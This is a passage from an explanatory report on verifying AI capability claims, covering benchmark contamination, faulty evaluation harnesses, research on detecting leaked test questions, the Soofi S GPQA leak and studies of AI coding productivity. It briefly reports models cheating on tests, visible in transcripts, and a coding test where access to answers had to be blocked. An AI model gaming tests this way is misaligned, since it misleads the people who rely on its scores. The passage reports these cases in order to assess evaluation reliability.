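Most of the checks that needed few resources were possible because the model weights could be downloaded. Outsiders used the weights to rerun small mathematics models, sample base models hundreds of times and have Qwen complete truncated test questions. The cheating was visible in transcripts, and IQuest-Coder's mistake was visible in published test records. The hidden-question tests required none of these, but only the few organisations that hold the questions could run them.

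The companies in these cases hadn't published their training data, so nobody settled a charge of contamination by searching it. The evidence against Qwen was indirect, and the charge against Meta is still open.

Public access alone didn't make correction fast. The tasks and tests of SWE-bench Verified were public for all 18 months before OpenAI abandoned it, and the DeepSpeed fault was in public code for about as long. The quickest corrections were to Maverick and IQuest-Coder, and they came when a surprising result attracted attention and the developer had published what outsiders needed to check it.

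### Rankings and rates of progress

Some corrections mainly changed which model or method ranked ahead. Maverick fell 30 places, and the mixed-policy methods lost their lead over ordinary training. Neither correction is much evidence of how fast the field was moving, since the other chatbots kept their ratings and ordinary training proved better than people had thought.

Other corrections mostly preserved the ranking of models but changed the estimate of progress. When Epoch AI fixed FrontierMath, scores rose while the ranking stayed mostly the same. When Cursor blocked access to the answers on one coding test, Claude Opus 4.8 stayed ahead of Opus 4.6, but its lead shrank from about 15 points to 6.

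An error that affects every model equally does little harm to a comparison. If leaked test data adds five points to both an old model's score and a new one's, the gap between them is still right. But if it adds two points to the old model's score and ten to the new one's, eight points of the apparent progress are false. This can easily happen, because newer models have usually trained on later copies of the web.

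### Errors that made models look worse

FrontierMath's faulty problems, SWE-bench's overly strict tests and ARC-AGI-3's Standard harness all lowered scores. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme example. Soofi S, a model built by a publicly funded German consortium, first scored 9.8% on a mathematics test called Minerva-500. The harness had cut off each answer at the first blank line or after 1,024 tokens, often before the model reached its result. With a limit of 4,096 tokens and no stop at blank lines, the same model scored 79.4%.

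Progress looks larger than it is when the baseline's score is too low, as with Qwen and R1-Distill, and smaller when the new model's score is too low. Droste and colleagues avoided the problem by using the corrected settings to retest every model in their comparison.

### What existing checks miss

Critics caught the errors in these cases, often within months. That doesn't show that capability claims are easy to verify, because the cases can't include errors that nobody caught. If outsiders expose ten bad claims in a year, the total could be twelve or a hundred.

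Researchers can estimate how much a check misses by planting errors and seeing whether it finds them. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) did this with leaked test questions. They randomly split six mathematics and science benchmarks in half and trained models on one half of each, using worked solutions from a stronger model. They tested whether ten detection methods could tell the two halves apart. Many of these methods look for signs that a model is more confident about questions it was trained on.

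Wang and colleagues report each method's *AUROC*, the probability that it ranks a random leaked question as more suspicious than a random unseen one. A perfect detector scores 100%, and random guessing scores 50%.

Including the leaked questions in supervised fine-tuning raised the average benchmark score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 38.4% to 47.2%. Three simple contamination detectors then had an average AUROC of 73%, and the strongest method, which assumes access to data like the model's training data, reached 89%. After the researchers briefly trained the model with GRPO on clean problems, the simple detectors fell to 58% on average and the strongest to 80%. After a longer run, the simple detectors were close to chance.

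The brief GRPO training hid much of the evidence of the leak but removed little of the benefit. The contaminated model still scored 45.6%, about 5 points more than a model trained in the same two stages without the leak. Clipping, the GRPO rule that may also explain gains from random rewards, seems to have hidden the leak. One detector's AUROC fell by 14.2 points during GRPO with clipping, but by only 2.2 without it. As GRPO made the model more confident overall, the difference between leaked and unseen questions shrank.

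Leaks at the end of training were even harder to detect. Wang and colleagues trained four finished reasoning models one last time, on only leaked questions and worked solutions. Average scores rose by 2.7 to 11.8 points, and no detector had an average AUROC above 66% for any of the four. The completion test that exposed Qwen's leak scored only 50% to 57%, so a model can evidently benefit from a leaked question without learning to recite it.

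The leaks in this experiment were deliberate, and the models had only 7 to 14 billion parameters. The experiment shows that contamination can escape the usual detectors, but not how often it does so in published models.

### Test questions in other words

Even developers struggle to filter paraphrased test questions out of their own training data. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for such questions in Olmo 3's public training data. They searched all the data from the later training stages and a random 1% of the rest, about 260 gigabytes in total. Software found the training texts closest in meaning to each test question, and a language model then judged whether those texts posed the same task or supplied the idea needed to solve it.

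They found at least one such duplicate for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competition programming tasks, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. Standard filters mostly match shared strings of text, so they miss paraphrases. The best single filter removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates. All the filters together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and only 0.6% of those for MBPP.

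The figure for MBPP is less serious than it sounds. One of its exercises asks for a function that flattens a nested list. Any large collection of Python code will contain such a function, and a human learner would probably see one too. Duplicates are a problem when they raise a benchmark score more than they improve the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure.

To test for this, Spiesberger and colleagues used MuSR, a reasoning benchmark for which they had found no duplicates in Olmo's data. They wrote four new versions of each question in one half of the benchmark and included these 500 versions in a set of 10,000 training examples. They trained Olmo 3 and two Qwen models on this set, and copies of the models on a clean set. After ten passes through the data, the contaminated models scored 10 to 11 points higher than the clean ones on the other half of MuSR, which they had never seen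 in any form. Keeping that half secret would therefore not have prevented contamination from raising scores on it.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Part of Olmo's lead arose because the clean model's score on the unseen half fell from 57.4% to 51.0% between the fifth and tenth passes. The researchers also took the rate of duplication from MBPP, whose simple exercises are probably much more common in training data than hard reasoning problems. The timing of a leak also matters, since *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* reports that extra training on fresh data weakens the effect of test questions in a model's early training data.

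Some gains from training on duplicates seem to reflect ordinary learning. Reworded MBPP exercises raised the score on a separate programming test from 55.3% to 67.0%, though reworded logic puzzles from another benchmark, ZebraLogic, didn't help on the unseen half. Spiesberger and colleagues describe benchmark gains as partly shallow but not illusory, and warn against using their results to debunk language models.

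### The GPQA leak in Soofi S

In July 2026, open training data revealed that paraphrased test questions had accidentally leaked into the training data for Soofi S. The developers had meant one of its training sets to contain paraphrases of the training questions from 25 benchmarks. GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, has no training questions, but the website that hosts its test questions labels them "train" by default. The developers' software relied on that label, so the training set included paraphrases of the test questions in English and German.

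People outside the project found the questions by reading the published dataset shortly after its release. Droste and colleagues confirmed the leak, withdrew the GPQA scores and recalculated the average for every model in their comparison. They also found that the same mistake had put three more benchmarks in the data, though they had not reported scores on those. One of them, TruthfulQA, is a proxy for alignment that tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, so a careless label can contaminate alignment tests as easily as science tests.

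The developers had followed the model's GPQA score during training and noticed nothing odd. On the Diamond subset, it rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4%, with no jump when the leaked questions entered training. The 11.1-point gain didn't stand out because the score on a broader set of science and mathematics questions, which was not among the four affected benchmarks, rose by 9.0 points. Much of the GPQA gain may have been real. Droste and colleagues withdrew the score but did not estimate what it would have been without the leak.

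If Soofi S had been a closed model, the score might still stand. Nobody outside the company could have read the data, and a rerun would have produced the same inflated result. Epoch AI, for example, runs GPQA Diamond itself and compares its results with the scores developers report. This can reveal that a score was misreported, but not that test questions had leaked.

The developers now check each dataset against a list of approved portions, which should prevent a repeat of this mistake. They also screen training data for strings of words that appear in their tests, but Spiesberger and colleagues found that such filters miss most paraphrases.

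Outsiders can find such errors only in open data, so a count of known leaks makes open developers look worse than closed ones. Spiesberger and colleagues say that assuming Olmo's data is unusually contaminated would be unfair and would discourage other developers from publishing theirs.

### Use and revenue as checks

Another reply is that benchmark errors matter little because customers eventually find out whether a model is useful. Software development is the best place to test this, since companies keep detailed records of the work.

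In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a software company set its engineers a goal of doubling their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers the records of 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from a baseline of 21.2 to 44.3. The company reached its target in the tenth month.

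AI probably didn't cause the whole increase. He and colleagues compared how much each developer's output changed after they started using AI with how much their colleagues' output changed in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use reached in April 2026. This figure is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Two stricter methods put the average effect of starting to use AI at only about 14% and 18%, and neither result is statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers think these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

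The records are much better evidence about AI coding tools in general than about any particular model. Three new Claude models came out during the study, and many people regarded the last two as large advances. The researchers tried to measure the effect of each release. As a control, they also tested a made-up release in August 2025, when no model came out, and it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. Use of the tools was growing so steeply that they couldn't separate the effect of a better model from the general rise.

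Spending is an even poorer guide. Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company's monthly spending on the programming tool Claude Code rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. The spending figures exclude Cursor, a rival tool the company dropped during this period. Still, anyone who judged Claude Code by what the company spent on it would have greatly overestimated the growth in output.

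Pull requests also don't measure the value of the extra code. They got larger, so developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces, and the proportion that reversed an earlier change didn't rise. But people reviewed only 68% of pull requests by the end of the study, down from 89%, so they may have missed some faults.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examines how much of the extra code reached customers. It uses data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers to compare those who adopted AI tools (autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone) with similar developers a year earlier. Developers who had adopted all three wrote about 17 times as many lines of code and saved 180% more changes to it, but they worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases. New apps became more common in most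 of the four app marketplaces studied, but total use of apps in the first three months after launch did not increase in any of them.

Demirer and colleagues attribute this pattern to work that people still do, such as reviewing code. In their model, the output *Y* of each stage depends on the work *X* that arrives from the previous stage and the human effort *H* at this one. Their results fit an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25, which means that extra *X* makes up poorly for a shortage of *H*. If the two inputs have equal weight, an assumption made here for simplicity, the formula is

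*Y* = (½*X*^−3 + ½*H*^−3)^(−1/3).

Suppose *X* and *H* both start at 1. Doubling *X* raises output by 21%, and multiplying it by ten raises output by 26%. Any further increase in *X* adds at most a tiny fraction of a percentage point. A model could therefore become much better at writing code while customers receive little more, so a small rise in releases doesn't refute a claim about coding ability.

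A controlled experiment would measure the benefit more directly, but they are becoming harder to run. METR found that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers by about 20% in the first half of 2025, and it began a larger experiment that August. METR (2026) reported that the new data gave an unreliable signal, mainly because more developers declined to take part if it meant working without AI. METR thinks this probably made the measured benefit too small. The refusals are evidence that developers value the tools, but they don't show how much faster the tools make them.

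Revenue can show that many customers find a product useful enough to keep paying for it, so the product's abilities are unlikely to be mostly imaginary. But it can't confirm or refute a particular claim, such as o3's 25% on FrontierMath. Evidence from use also arrives slowly. The company that He and colleagues studied took ten months to reach its target, and by then two newer Claude models had followed the one released in September 2025.

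Using an AI system can reveal misbehaviour as well as ability, as it did for Redwood Research's author. But customers can discover only misbehaviour that occurs in their own work and that they can recognise.
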